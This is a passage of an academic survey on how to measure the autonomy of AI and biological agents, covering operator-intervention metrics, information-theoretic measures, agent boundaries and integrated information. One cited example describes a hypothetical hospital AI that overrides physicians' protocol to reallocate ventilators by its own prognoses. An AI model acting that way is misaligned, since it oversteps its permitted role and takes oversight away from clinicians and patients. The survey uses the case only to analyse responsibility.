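Records of use can show what role operators actually play. They might include how long an agent works between interventions, what share of its requests people approve and how often someone stops it partway through a task. These figures are hard to interpret, because long stretches without an intervention could mean that users trust the agent, that its tasks are harmless or that nobody is paying attention.

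Task length is another common measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon bears on autonomy because it measures what a model can bring about without help, but it does not measure how much freedom operators give the model. One operator might approve every command, while another leaves the same model to work overnight. The test suite also limits the measurement, because once a model completes nearly all the longest tasks, the result is at best a lower bound.

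The philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel rate AI agents' autonomy separately from their efficacy, which is their power to affect their environment. The separation is sensible even if autonomy ratings overlap with capability scores in practice, because a single total could not distinguish a powerful, closely supervised agent from a weak, unsupervised one.

### A four-part profile

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, replace levels with four numbers that compare an AI agent with the person who supervises it. Their motivating example is a hospital system that overrides the physicians' protocol and reallocates ventilators based on its own prognoses. They ask when people can still hold an individual responsible for the result.

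*Epistemic autonomy* is the degree to which the agent forms beliefs independently of its supervisor. With $B_a$ for the agent's beliefs and $B_h$ for the human's,

$$\alpha^E = 1 - \frac{I(B_a;B_h)}{H(B_a)}.$$

If the hospital system's beliefs have 4 bits of entropy and share 3 bits with the physician's, this is 0.25.

*Executive autonomy* is the probability that the agent acts outside an approved set:

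$$\alpha^X = 1 - P(A_a \in A_{\text{app}}).$$

The approved set contains every action the supervisor would choose with probability above $1/(2|A|)$, where $|A|$ is the number of available actions. With ten possible allocations, the threshold is 5%. If the system picks an approved allocation in 80% of cases, its executive autonomy is 0.2.

*Evaluative autonomy* is the distance between the agent's utility function $U_a$ and the supervisor's $U_h$, as a share of the largest possible distance:

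$$\alpha^D = \frac{\|U_a-U_h\|_2}{\sup_U\|U-U_h\|_2}.$$

If the physician gives a patient's survival a value of 1 and death a value of 0, while a badly specified system gives both 0.5, the result is 0.5.

*Social autonomy* is based on communication with other agents. If $c_{\text{self}}$ is the number of exchanges that the agent starts itself and $c_{\text{dir}}$ the number that people direct it to make,

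$$\alpha^S = \frac{c_{\text{self}}}{c_{\text{self}}+c_{\text{dir}}+1}.$$

Eight exchanges of its own and one directed exchange give 8/10 = 0.8.

Tibebu and Shemtaga combine the four values in a weighted average, with positive weights that add up to 1. The hospital system scores 0.44 with equal weights, 0.66 if social autonomy gets a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, and 0.30 if executive autonomy gets the 0.7 instead. Their main theorem holds for any positive weights, so it can't be used to choose among them, and the profile is more informative than the average.

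The profile covers more kinds of independence than a count of approvals does, but two of its formulas do not quite match their descriptions. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that human input fully determines the agent's beliefs when epistemic autonomy is 0. Mutual information cannot establish this, as we saw with the two notes recording one coin toss. If the agent and the physician read the same monitor and draw the same conclusions, epistemic autonomy is 0 even though neither has influenced the other. An agent with random beliefs gets the maximum score of 1.

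Executive autonomy likewise measures whether the supervisor would probably have chosen the same action, not whether anyone approved it. An agent that works alone for a year and always does what its supervisor would have done scores 0, although its supervisor may count only as an observer on the scale of Feng and colleagues. Whether the agent acts as its supervisor would may matter more for safety, but it is closer to agreement than to independence. Social autonomy rises with the amount of communication. An agent that starts one exchange scores 0.5 and an agent that starts 99 scores 0.99, even if nobody directs either of them.

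Calculating all four numbers also requires a great deal of knowledge. Tibebu and Shemtaga assume a single causal model that contains the states and actions of every person and AI agent, the outcomes, and the probabilities of all outside influences. They also assume that the sets of possible observations, states, actions and outcomes are finite, that each person follows a fixed though unknown policy during the analysis, and that the network of who interacts with whom does not change. An analyst studying a real hospital would need to know the physician's probability of choosing each possible allocation and the utility functions of the physician and the software. Only the count of messages is easy to obtain. Tibebu and Shemtaga mention a proposal by Cihon and others to measure autonomy levels from an agent's code, which would require much less of the analyst.

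The theorem about responsibility uses *compound* autonomy, the product of the executive and epistemic values. For the hospital system above, this is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, far below its average score of 0.44. The theorem applies when every AI agent's compound autonomy exceeds a threshold and people and AI agents influence each other in a loop. Under a further assumption about how the agents' actions arise, no scheme that assigns responsibility to individuals can then meet all four of these conditions: responsibility follows causal contribution, it stays within what each agent could foresee, someone bears a non-trivial share for every type of outcome, and the shares together cover all of the responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga confirmed their predictions on 3,000 synthetic groups. This checks the mathematics but leaves open whether anyone could estimate the values for a real group.

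### Control exercised in advance

These measures are more practical than Φ and the six-point test because most of them do not require the analyst to know how the system works inside. A regulator can ask who may stop an agent and how often anyone does. Operators can also change how autonomous an agent is by these measures by adding or removing an approval step, but they cannot change a system's self-production this way.

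But a measure that ignores an agent's internal workings also misses most of the control that its designers exert. Two rovers could cross the same field without any messages from Earth. Engineers scripted every move of one rover before launch, using a detailed map, while the other works out its route from its camera images. The same operator only observes them, and neither receives any outside control during the crossing. If their wheels and sensors are alike, their empowerment is also the same. Froese and colleagues similarly criticized definitions of autonomy that a fully scripted robot can meet.

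Counting the script as external control because people wrote it would leave every artificial agent with little or no autonomy. People also wrote the route-finding program, and developers chose the trained model's data and objective. Counting only the control exerted while the agent runs avoids this result, but it makes the score depend on when the engineers did their work.

Task complexity partly distinguishes the two rovers, because the scripted one has only one way to do its task. But the analyst learns this from the design, not from the record of interactions. An analyst who does not know the design can see the difference only when something unexpected happens. If a boulder rolls onto the route, the rover with cameras can go around it, while the scripted rover drives into it and needs its operators.

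## Where the agent ends and its environment begins

A scripted rover seems to govern itself if its script counts as part of the rover, but not if the script counts as a message from the engineers. For nearly every measure of autonomy, the analyst has to make this kind of choice about which variables belong to the system before starting the calculation.

Moving the boundary leaves the wiring unchanged but can turn one example machine into another. The copier has a self-prediction of 0 bits. If the source of its coin tosses also counts as part of the system, one cell holds a fresh toss and another copies it a step later. This enlarged machine is the recording coin, which has a self-prediction of 1 bit. The delay line's second cell is a copier if the first cell counts as environment. A single cell of the clock still has a self-prediction of 1 bit, but its conditional self-prediction drops to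 0 because the other cell, now part of the environment, determines its next value.

### Agents as moving patterns

For some systems, no fixed set of variables gives the right boundary. In the Game of Life, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. *Emergence Explained* points out that none of these rules is a rule for making gliders. Yet a glider, a five-cell pattern that moves across the grid, keeps its identity while it changes cells. After eight steps, none of the cells it started on is live.

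Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, concludes that a set of variables cannot serve as a general definition of an agent, because a definition must allow for anything that known agents and lifelike patterns do. Such patterns extend over space and time and can move from one set of variables to another. They can also appear elsewhere, or not at all, when the same universe starts from a different state. The usual model of an agent interacting with an environment rules out this last possibility, because the same variables make up the agent in every run.

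Biehl instead looks for particular patterns of values, spread over both space and time, in which every part makes the other parts more probable. For a pattern $x$ and a division $\pi$ of it into blocks $b$, the integration is

$$\log_2\frac{p(x)}{\prod_{b\in\pi}p(x_b)}.$$

The pattern's score is the lowest value over all possible divisions, and a pattern that scores above 0 is an *entity*. Suppose the copier's input is 1 and its cell holds a 1 one step later. Each event has probability 1/2, and so does the pair, so the score is $\log_2(0.5/0.25) = 1$ bit. Two successive values of the cell alone are independent, so they score 0. The entity is the bit that travels from the input into the cell, and it crosses the boundary assumed in the earlier calculations.

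Because a pattern's score covers its whole lifetime, the method could in principle determine whether a glider survives a collision. Biehl notes that integrated information theory and an early version of the Markov blanket theory described below identify patterns separately at each time step, so they do not specify which pattern at one step continues which pattern at the previous step. But his calculation is infeasible for large systems without major approximations, and even his tiny test systems contained some counterintuitive entities.

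Soap bubbles also count as entities, so an agent has to meet further conditions. Biehl says that an entity acts if the same surroundings could have contained a different entity that would have done something else next. This means that an entity's surroundings alone can't determine what it will do. *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (2017) applies such definitions to gliders but leaves goals to future work.

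### Searching for the boundary

Krakauer and colleagues also prefer to discover the boundary, but they search among sets of variables. They start with a small system and move variables into it from the environment until doing so no longer improves how well the system predicts its own future. But adding an unconnected machine can also improve this prediction, so the rule would merge the two clocks in separate rooms.

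A second criterion is that the information flow $J$ from the environment should fall. Let $\Delta S$ be the variable that moves inside and $E'$ what remains outside. The new flow is

$$J' = J - I(S_{t+1};\Delta S_t|S_t) + I(\Delta S_{t+1};E'_t|S_t,\Delta S_t,S_{t+1}).$$

The subtracted term is influence that has become internal, and the added term is influence that the new variable receives from outside. For the copier and the source of its input, the result is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. Both criteria therefore favour treating the copier and its source as one individual. The flow criterion does not help with the two clocks, because $J$ is 0 with or without the second one. It also sets no limit on how far to extend the system, since a system that includes the whole universe has no environment, so its $J$ is 0.

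Maximising Φ avoids these problems, because Φ falls to 0 when the analyst adds an unconnected part. But the resulting border can depend on the system's current state, as it did in the yeast model. Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia studied this effect in *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model*, using three units: a sensor, a motor and an environment. Signals run from the environment to the sensor, then to the motor and back to the environment. An extra connection from the motor to the sensor lets the agent modulate its own input.

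When the extra connection is weak, the whole loop has the highest Φ. When it is strong, the sensor and motor alone do, because the agent is then practically blind to its environment. At a strength of about 1.1, slightly above the 1.0 of the connections that form the loop, the border moves back and forth as the state changes. Aguilera and colleagues propose this movement as a mark of agency. With $\Delta$ for the agent's Φ minus that of the whole loop, and angle brackets for averages over time, their measure is

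$$\langle|\Delta|\rangle - |\langle\Delta\rangle|.$$

The score is 0.1 if $\Delta$ alternates between 0.1 and −0.1, and 0 if $\Delta$ is always 0.1. Agents were also evolved to stay in the light as it switched between two squares. When the task was not trivial, the successful agents were close to this kind of transition.

The result is suggestive, but it comes from a model with one sensor and one motor. It also conflicts with Juel and colleagues' definition, which requires an agent to have stable borders. An agent whose border never moved would score 0 here, even if it controlled its actions well.

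### Markov blankets

A third way to find a boundary comes from statistics. A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that separates internal variables from external ones, in the sense that someone who knows the blanket learns nothing more about the inside from the outside:

$$I(\text{internal};\text{external}\,|\,\text{blanket}) = 0.$$

In a network of causes, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other causes of those effects. In the delay line, for example, an input bit passes through the first cell on its way to the second. The value in the first cell is enough to predict the next value of the second, so the first cell acts as a blanket between the input and the second cell.

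Karl Friston made Markov blankets central to his *free energy principle*, a theory of how brains and other self-organising systems persist. He divides the blanket into sensory states, which the inside does not influence, and active states, which the outside does not influence. A system with such a blanket behaves as if it were inferring the causes of its sensory states and acting to keep those states unsurprising, a process called *active inference*.

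In *The Markov blankets of life* (2018), Kirchhoff, Parr, Friston and colleagues use Markov blankets to describe the boundaries of autonomous systems. They claim that every living system has a Markov blanket and would cease to exist without it. Blankets can contain other blankets, from parts of cells up to whole organisms, and may extend beyond the body to include parts of the local environment.

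For Kirchhoff and colleagues, a blanket marks a system's boundary but is not enough to make the system autonomous. Two pendulum clocks hanging from a movable beam fall into step, with the beam as the blanket between them. They call this *mere* active inference. An autonomous system needs *adaptive* active inference, the ability to anticipate the results of different actions and choose among them. An animal that cannot swim, for example, has to keep away from a riverbank without first falling in.

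*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2021) objects that the theory treats a property of a scientist's model as a boundary in the world. The paper distinguishes *Pearl blankets*, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, from *Friston blankets*. A Pearl blanket is a tool for reasoning about a scientist's network model, and it has proved useful in statistics. A Friston blanket is supposed to be a real boundary between an organism and its surroundings. The success of Pearl blankets does not show that Friston blankets exist. According to Bruineberg and colleagues, conclusions about real boundaries require further metaphysical premises and depend mostly on them.

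Physical separation does not guarantee statistical separation. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) gives the example of water slowly crossing a membrane until its concentration is equal on both sides. The membrane still separates the two sides physically, but their states have become correlated.

*The empire strikes back* (2021) answers the criticism by arguing that Pearl and Friston blankets are one construct in two mathematical settings: static inference and random processes that unfold over time. Another defence, *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022), rejects the sharp division and describes a range of interpretations between treating a blanket as a tool and treating it as a real boundary. Others think the criticism did not go far enough. *There is no “inference within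 a model”* denies that either kind of blanket can settle where the mind ends, and *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) places the blanket "in the eye of the beholder".

Critics also pointed out that flames and organisms exchange matter with their surroundings and have moving borders, so a fixed set of variables cannot be their blanket. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) replies that many objections apply only to static blankets, and lets the blanket move with the object. This deals with the glider's problem but does not show that an object has only one blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues' main point also still holds, even if the two kinds of blanket share the same mathematics. A calculation can find a set of variables that screens the inside from the outside, but the reason to call that set the agent's border has to come from outside the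 calculation.

### An agent that keeps notes

Choosing a boundary is especially hard for software agents because they have no membrane to suggest one. For example, a language-model agent might be carrying out one of two plans. At noon, the plan is in both a notes file and the agent's context window (the text the model can take into account as it works). By midnight the session has ended and the context window is empty, but the file remains. Each morning the agent reads the file and continues with the same plan. An observer who doesn't know which plan it is has 1 bit of uncertainty.

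The table gives the results in bits for two boundaries and two time steps. $A^*$ is self-prediction and $A_1$ is conditional self-prediction.

| System | Time step | $A^*$ | $A_1$ | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context window only | Noon to next noon | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Context window only | Midnight to noon | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Context window and file | Noon to next noon | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Context window and file | Midnight to noon | 1 | 1 | 0 |

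The agent behaves identically in all four rows. If the file counts as part of the environment, the agent looks like a copier when measured from midnight, because the environment supplies its plan every morning. If the file counts as part of the agent, the agent has the same scores as the clock.

Including the file in the agent seems natural if only the agent writes to it. Suppose instead that an operator tosses a coin at 11 p.m. every night and replaces the plan accordingly. If we measure from midnight with the file included, $A^*$ and $A_1$ are still 1 bit, although the operator made the decision an hour earlier. Both fall to 0 if we measure from noon to noon. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring raised a general version of this problem, which Biehl discusses. They argued that a realistic agent has no guaranteed memory of its own, because the environment can overwrite it, and that ultimately there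 is only one memory, in which the agent's data are embedded.

An analyst could count storage as part of the agent only if nothing else can write to it. This rule would exclude most context windows, which also contain users' messages and search results. That could leave only the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, inside the agent. The weights do not change while the agent runs, so every measure in the table is 0 and the agent is informationally closed, like a stone. The analyst could instead include only the text that the agent wrote, but then the boundary would divide a single document.

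Tools raise the same question. Suppose a search program passes one unpredictable bit from the web to the context window at each step, and the window keeps only the latest bit. The context window is a copier if the program is outside the agent. Counting the program as part of the agent makes the two together a delay line, and both $A^*$ and $A_1$ rise from 0 to 1 bit. $J$ is the better guide here because it stays at 1 bit, since the same information now enters through the program.

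A second agent can also count as environment or as part of the system. *AgentFlow* (2026) gives an example in which a research agent can search the web and hand over to an operations agent, which can send emails. The two share a stored memory, and every email needs a person's approval. The approval rule applies to none of the research agent's own tools, but it does apply to part of the pair's work, so the choice of boundary also affects the system's operational autonomy.

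Where we draw the boundary also affects self-determination. Suppose two agents start with different plans, and at each step each agent adopts the plan in the other's last message. They are then equivalent to the two cells of the clock. Each agent alone has an $A_1$ of 0, while the pair has an $A_1$ of 1 bit and a positive Φ.

### Time steps and levels of detail

The delay line, like the table, shows that the time step matters. Its self-prediction is 1 bit if we record its state at every step, but 0 if we record it at every second step, because by then new inputs have replaced the contents of both cells. A measure of the information an agent carries forward therefore has to use intervals short enough that the agent still holds that information at the next recording.

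The measurements also depend on the level of detail. Suppose an agent always keeps to its plan but answers in whichever of eight languages its user picks at random. The environment contributes $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits at every step if the analyst records the agent's exact words, but 0 bits if the analyst records only the plan, in which case the agent is informationally closed. Self-prediction is 1 bit either way. Both descriptions are accurate, and the choice between them depends on whether the language of the answer matters for the analyst's question. Theory may not help with this choice. Spector and Graham (2022) object that the free energy principle does not identify the large-scale or small-scale variables needed to understand the brain.

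### Agency relative to a frame

According to Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, choices like these are unavoidable. They argue that any measurement of agency is relative to a *reference frame*, just as a measurement of speed is. They start from the definition of agency by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, divide it into four conditions, and argue that each one requires a commitment that the system itself does not settle:

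- *Boundary*: a person's stick may or may not count as part of the person. Likewise, an agent with a neural network may include all the layers or only the last few, and this can change which policy is optimal for it.
- *Source of action*: whether an action originates in the system depends on which variables the analyst puts in the causal model.
- *Goal*: a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. Since any behaviour fits some goal, the analyst needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
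- *Adaptation*: a fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work. Its weakest step is inferring that the choice of frame is arbitrary because several frames are plausible. A bacterium, for example, produces its own membrane, which is a good reason to draw the boundary there rather than through the middle of the cell. Abel and colleagues mention one possible principle for choosing a frame, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we should treat a system as an agent when doing so helps us predict or explain it, but they leave open which principles are defensible.

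A quantity can be measured objectively even if its value depends on the frame of reference. A train passenger moves at 0 km/h relative to the seat and 100 km/h relative to the track, and physicists can convert one value into the other. Krakauer and colleagues' equation for $J'$ allows a similar conversion for information flow, because it gives the exact change when a variable is reassigned from one side of the boundary to the other. For measures like this, stating the boundary, the time step and the variables is enough to make a result reproducible.

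The commitment about goals is harder to handle, because no equation converts a verdict under one principle into a verdict under another. Two analysts who disagree about whether the broken thermostat has a meaningful goal can each state their frame clearly and still be unable to reconcile their results.

Comparing different systems is also difficult, even with purely informational measures. Two trains can share the track as a frame of reference, but no obvious boundary applies to both a bacterium and the note-keeping agent. An analyst can at least calculate the scores for every plausible boundary. If one agent scores higher than another under all of them, the ranking does not depend on the choice. For the note-keeping agent, $A_1$ ranges from 0 to 1 bit depending on the boundary, which is the full range for a single binary plan. Its ranking against another agent with one binary plan could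 therefore depend entirely on whether the file counts as part of the note-keeping agent.

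## Whether behaviour is enough or the mechanism matters

Analysts who agree on an agent's boundary can still disagree about what to measure. One may hold that agents are equally autonomous if they do the same things in the same circumstances. Another may want to know how each agent produces its behaviour before scoring its autonomy.

The case for relying on behaviour is partly practical. People judge each other's independence without looking inside each other's heads, and an agent affects its operators and users only through what it does. The case for looking at the mechanism is that autonomy concerns where behaviour comes from. A puppet and an actor can make the same gestures, but the puppet's gestures come from the person holding the strings.

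The puppet example also shows that whether behaviour is enough depends on what counts as behaviour. If behaviour includes how a system would respond to any input, then cutting the strings is a behavioural test, and the puppet fails it without anyone inspecting its internal mechanism.

### Degrees of sameness

Two systems match most loosely when they succeed equally at a task, as two drivers can reach the same address by different roads. They can also produce identical records, as the clock and two separate flipping cells do when the cells start at opposite values. The strictest match is between behavioural twins, which have the same *input–output function*, so they would give the same outputs for every possible sequence of inputs, including those nobody has tried.

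The last cell in a simple row of 100 cells can show the same alternation as one cell of the clock for 100 steps. The row starts out filled with alternating 0s and 1s, and each cell passes its value to the next at every step. But signals in the row run only one way, so its Φ is 0, while the clock's is above 0.

Twins can also differ on measures that use only recorded activity. The row fills with 0s from behind as its load runs out, passing through 100 different states. Each state determines the next, so the row's self-prediction over those 100 steps is $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits, while the clock's is 1 bit. An engineer could also add ten cells behind the copier that pass old inputs along and never affect its output, so the enlarged machine would behave exactly like the copier.

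| Machines with the same output | Self-prediction $A^*$ (bits) | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1 | above 0 |
| Row of 100 loaded cells | about 6.6 | 0 |
| Copier | 0 | 0 |
| Copier with ten idle cells | 10 | 0 |

A measure can be observational without being behavioural. Self-prediction, for example, uses a record of the system's internal states, which someone who sees only the output does not have.

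### Equally successful agents with different wiring

To investigate whether internal structure should matter, Albantakis evolved agents that could solve the same task in different ways. The agents had to follow a path marked with turn symbols. They had four or five sensors, three motor units and at most four hidden units, each with a value of 0 or 1. The sensors registered whether the agent was on the path, off the path or at a turn, and which symbol marked the turn. Evolution shaped the connections and the logical rule of each unit. Agents gained points for each path location they visited and for finishing early, and lost a quarter of a point for each step off the path.

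Albantakis ran the evolution 50 times in each of three conditions and took one agent from the last generation of each run. The turn symbols kept the same meaning in the easy condition but not in the two harder ones, one with two symbols and one with four. All 50 agents in the easy condition completed every path, compared with 31 in the two-symbol condition and 16 in the four-symbol condition.

These 97 agents had quite different internal structures. They used 1.9 hidden units on average in the easy condition and 3.4 in each of the harder ones. In all three conditions, some agents had loops between hidden units, while others had only loops from a unit back to itself. Albantakis scored all the agents on measures that she sorts into three groups.

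| Group | What the measures concern | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Self-determination | How far the system determines its own internal states | $A^*$, $A_4$, effective information |
| Closure | Whether the system forms an entity separate from its environment | Information flow $J$, Φ, the largest set of units joined in loops |
| Agency | Whether the system's actions come from its internal mechanisms | Share of the causes of its actions that lie in hidden units |

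The clearest contrast was between the two versions of conditional self-prediction. The networks contain no randomness, so $A_4$ is the uncertainty that remains about an agent's hidden and motor units given its last four sensor readings. $A_4$ was about 1 bit higher in the harder conditions and hardly varied within each condition, apparently because evolution had left the agents with little idle memory.

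The interventional version starts from all possible states equally often, including states an agent never enters while following a path. This score was also higher on average in the harder conditions, but it varied widely within each one. The two versions correlate at 0.70, so each accounts for about half of the other's variance. Since $A_4$ hardly varies within a condition, most of that agreement probably comes from differences between tasks rather than between agents.

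The definition of $A^*$ explains its near-perfect correlation with plain entropy. $A^*$ equals the entropy of the system's state minus the uncertainty that remains once the previous state is known. In a network without randomness, only new sensor readings contribute to that remaining uncertainty, so agents with more varied states score higher almost automatically.

The share of actions caused from within does not correlate with the other autonomy measures and can differ sharply from them in a single agent. One agent from the easy condition had a high share of internally caused actions, but its Φ was 0 and its interventional self-determination was low. Another agent from the same condition had a low share but intermediate self-determination. An agent from the two-symbol condition scored high on all three measures. Combining the measures into a single total could therefore give similar scores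 to agents that differ in every respect Albantakis measured.

She also used *Lempel–Ziv complexity*, which measures how hard a string is to compress. The algorithm reads the string from left to right and starts a new "word" whenever it can no longer copy an earlier stretch. The string 0101010101010101 has three words: 0, 1 and a long copy of the pattern. The less regular 0110100010111001 has seven. Albantakis divided each agent's count by the average for random shuffles of the same string, so that an uneven mix of 0s and 1s would not affect the result.

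Complexity was lowest in the two-symbol condition when measured from activity recorded during the task. Albantakis then put each agent into every possible state, held its sensors constant and recorded what followed. The order of the conditions reversed, and the two-symbol agents were now the most complex. She concludes that the environment accounts for almost all the complexity of agents in the easy condition, while agents in the harder conditions are capable of more complex activity than they show during the task. Recordings of the task alone would therefore give the wrong order for how complex the agents' activity can be.

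She argues from these results that implementation matters for autonomy, and that two systems with equivalent behaviour may differ widely in how autonomous they are. The experiment supports a weaker claim, because the agents were equally successful but did not all behave the same way. Two of the 16 successful agents in the four-symbol condition had no connection to the symbol sensors and completed the paths using other strategies. Some of the variation in the interventional scores may therefore come from differences in behaviour.

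Albantakis could test the stronger claim with the agents she already has. Four hidden units have only 16 possible states, so a computer can determine exactly whether two agents would respond identically to every sequence of sensor readings. If the scores still differed among agents that respond identically, the difference could come only from the mechanism.

She also limits the study's scope. The agents' wiring changes between generations but stays fixed during an agent's life, and the agents do not produce or maintain themselves, so the results do not apply to constitutive autonomy.

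### Six measures of integration

Even measures that share a name and a purpose can disagree. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, compared six measures of how far a network is more than the sum of its parts. In their simulated networks, each node's next value is a weighted sum of the current values plus random noise:

$$X_{t+1} = KX_t + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $K$ contains the connection strengths and $\varepsilon_t$ is the noise.

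Their simplest network has two nodes, and every connection, including each node's connection to itself, has a strength of 0.4. The noise at the two nodes can be independent or correlated, as when one outside source disturbs both. The table gives the values calculated from the formulas for four of the measures, with self-prediction for comparison.

| Measure | What it counts | Independent noise (bits) | Noise correlated at 0.9 (bits) |
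|---|---|---|---|
| Self-prediction $A^*$ | Information the whole carries forward | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Whole minus sum $W$ | Self-prediction lost by splitting the network | 0.12 | −0.65 |
| Stochastic interaction | Uncertainty about the past gained by splitting it | 0.30 | 1.24 |
| Integrated synergy | Information about the future that no single part provides | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Causal density | Average information flow from one node to another | 0.15 | 0.02 |

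The connections are the same in both columns, but stochastic interaction quadruples, integrated synergy almost disappears and $W$ becomes negative. The other two measures require numerical optimisation. Decoder-based integrated information is the accuracy lost when an observer ignores the links between parts while decoding the past. It falls towards 0 as the noise becomes more correlated. Geometric integrated information is the distance from the network to the most similar network without those links, and it does not change.

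The rise in stochastic interaction is the most serious fault for measuring autonomy, because two nodes do not become more self-governing when a common outside source drives them both.

Mediano and colleagues then compared six networks of eight nodes with different wiring. The fully connected network scored lowest on all six measures, and a one-way ring scored highest on most of them. But the ring scored lowest on an index of small-world structure, which network theorists use to identify complex wiring. Integrated synergy and geometric integrated information ranked the six networks in the same order as plain self-prediction, so in this comparison they added nothing to a much simpler quantity. The ranking also depends on the overall strength of the connections. When Mediano and colleagues scaled the connections down, two networks that earlier researchers had optimised for a high $W$ overtook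 the ring on that measure.

Mediano and colleagues found that no two measures agreed consistently across all their tests. They recommend further developing integrated synergy, decoder-based integrated information and causal density, because these best reflect a balance between integration and independence of the parts. This supports using them to measure complexity, but it supports using them to measure autonomy only if one already accepts that autonomy consists in such a balance.

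Mediano and colleagues compared the measures only on linear networks with Gaussian noise, and every measure was calculated from recorded activity. They caution that such measures describe a system's dynamics, not its mechanism, and so may be poor approximations to the interventional Φ. The researchers also split each network only into equal halves. The papers that introduced the measures use different rules for splitting, which is another reason published values can differ.

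### Sixteen kinds of information flow

Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2025) later offered an explanation for this disagreement in *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*. They extended partial information decomposition, which divides information from two sources into shared, unique and synergistic parts. The original method distinguishes how the present holds the information but treats the future as a single block. The extension divides the future in the same way.

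For two elements, information can be shared by both, unique to the first, unique to the second or available only from the pair. With four possibilities now and four at the next step, there are 16 combinations, or *atoms*. Mediano and colleagues group them into six kinds of dynamics:

- *Storage*: information stays where it was.
- *Copying*: information in one element spreads to both.
- *Transfer*: information moves from one element to the other.
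- *Erasure*: information in both elements survives in only one.
- *Downward causation*: information held only by the pair passes to individual elements.
- *Upward causation*: information in individual elements passes to the pair as a whole.

Their examples show that systems can differ in these ways and still have the same score. In one system, the second cell copies the first, which takes a fresh random value at each step. This is the recording coin, and its $W$ of 1 bit is all transfer. In another, one cell computes the XOR of both while the other takes a random value. $W$ is again 1 bit, but the bit passes from the pair to a single cell. A third system chooses both values at random but preserves their parity, so equal values stay equal and different values stay different. Its $W$ is also 1 bit, although neither cell alone stores or transfers anything.

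The measures disagree because each adds up a different selection of atoms. $W$, for instance, is the sum of nine atoms minus the atom for information that both elements share and continue to share. Highly redundant systems therefore get negative scores. Mediano and colleagues propose a revised measure that adds that atom back.

In the clock's normal operation, both cells carry the same bit of information at every step. All the clock's information is therefore in the subtracted atom, which is why its observed $W$ is −1 bit and the revised measure gives 0. But two separate flipping cells with opposite starting values also get 0, because their record is identical. The taxonomy does distinguish the two systems when applied to uniform interventions, giving the clock 2 bits of transfer and the separate cells 2 bits of storage. It therefore helps an analyst name what is happening, but the analyst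 still has to intervene.

It also shows why agreement between measures can mislead. An element's self-prediction and its information flow to another element both include copying. Mediano and colleagues calculated the two quantities in 1,053 sets of recordings from biological, physical, social and artificial systems. The correlation between the quantities averaged 0.17, but fell to −0.001 after the researchers removed the effect of the shared copying. Two autonomy scores could likewise correlate partly because they include the same component, so such a correlation alone would not show that the scores support each other.

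The main weakness carries over from the original decomposition. Standard information theory supplies only 15 equations for the 16 atoms, so the analyst has to add a definition of shared information. Mediano and colleagues checked their results with a second definition, and the revised measure gave similar rankings under both, with a correlation of 0.95. *Decomposing past and future* proposes another definition. *DIPHINE* (2026) uses neural networks to estimate the atoms, which may extend the method to harder data but does not settle which definition to use.

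Mediano and colleagues conclude that no single number can describe the dynamics of a complex system. If they are right, anyone measuring autonomy should first say which kinds of information flow it requires, instead of looking for the best general measure of integration.

### The unfolding argument

A more radical objection targets every measure that depends on causal structure. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, direct it against theories that identify consciousness with a certain structure, including integrated information theory. It has four premises:

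1. Scientists study consciousness through physical measurements that rely on people's reports of their experience.
2. For any recurrent network, meaning one with loops, some feed-forward network has the same input–output function, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can distinguish two systems with the same input–output function unless it examines their internal workings.
4. Scientists cannot assume in advance that a certain kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the link between the two is what they want to discover.

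Suppose a recurrent network reports its experiences just as a person would, and a feed-forward network gives the same reports but has a Φ of 0. If a supporter of integrated information theory admits that the feed-forward network may be conscious, the theory is false. If the supporter insists that it is not conscious, no experiment can support the claim, and Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory is then outside science.

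The clock and the loaded row illustrate the second premise. Unfolding replaces a loop that runs many times with a longer chain that runs once, so the system gets larger. The clock needs two cells however long it runs, while the row needs one cell for every step, or 86,400 cells for a day at one step per second. Doerig and colleagues accept that feed-forward networks usually need many more units, and suggest that brains have loops because they must fit inside a skull.

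They also construct twins in the other direction. An engineer can insert a device with an arbitrarily high Φ into a feed-forward network and then add layers that undo its effect on the signal. The output stays the same, but Φ can be as high as the engineer likes. For a less artificial case, they point to programs that play Atari video games. Researchers reached superhuman scores first with a feed-forward network and later with a recurrent one. (This is a match in success, like that of Albantakis's agents, and not proof that the programs are twins.)

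The argument does not apply to theories that define consciousness by what a system does, because unfolding changes the wiring but preserves the function. For the same reason, measures of autonomy that use only inputs and outputs, such as empowerment and Zenil's programmability, give twins the same score.

### Replies to the argument

Supporters of integrated information theory had accepted that such twins exist before the argument appeared. *Consciousness* (2014) states that a feed-forward network can approximate the input–output relationships of any network with feedback, provided the computation has a maximum length, and concludes that there can be no ultimate Turing test for consciousness. The dispute is therefore about what the twins' existence implies.

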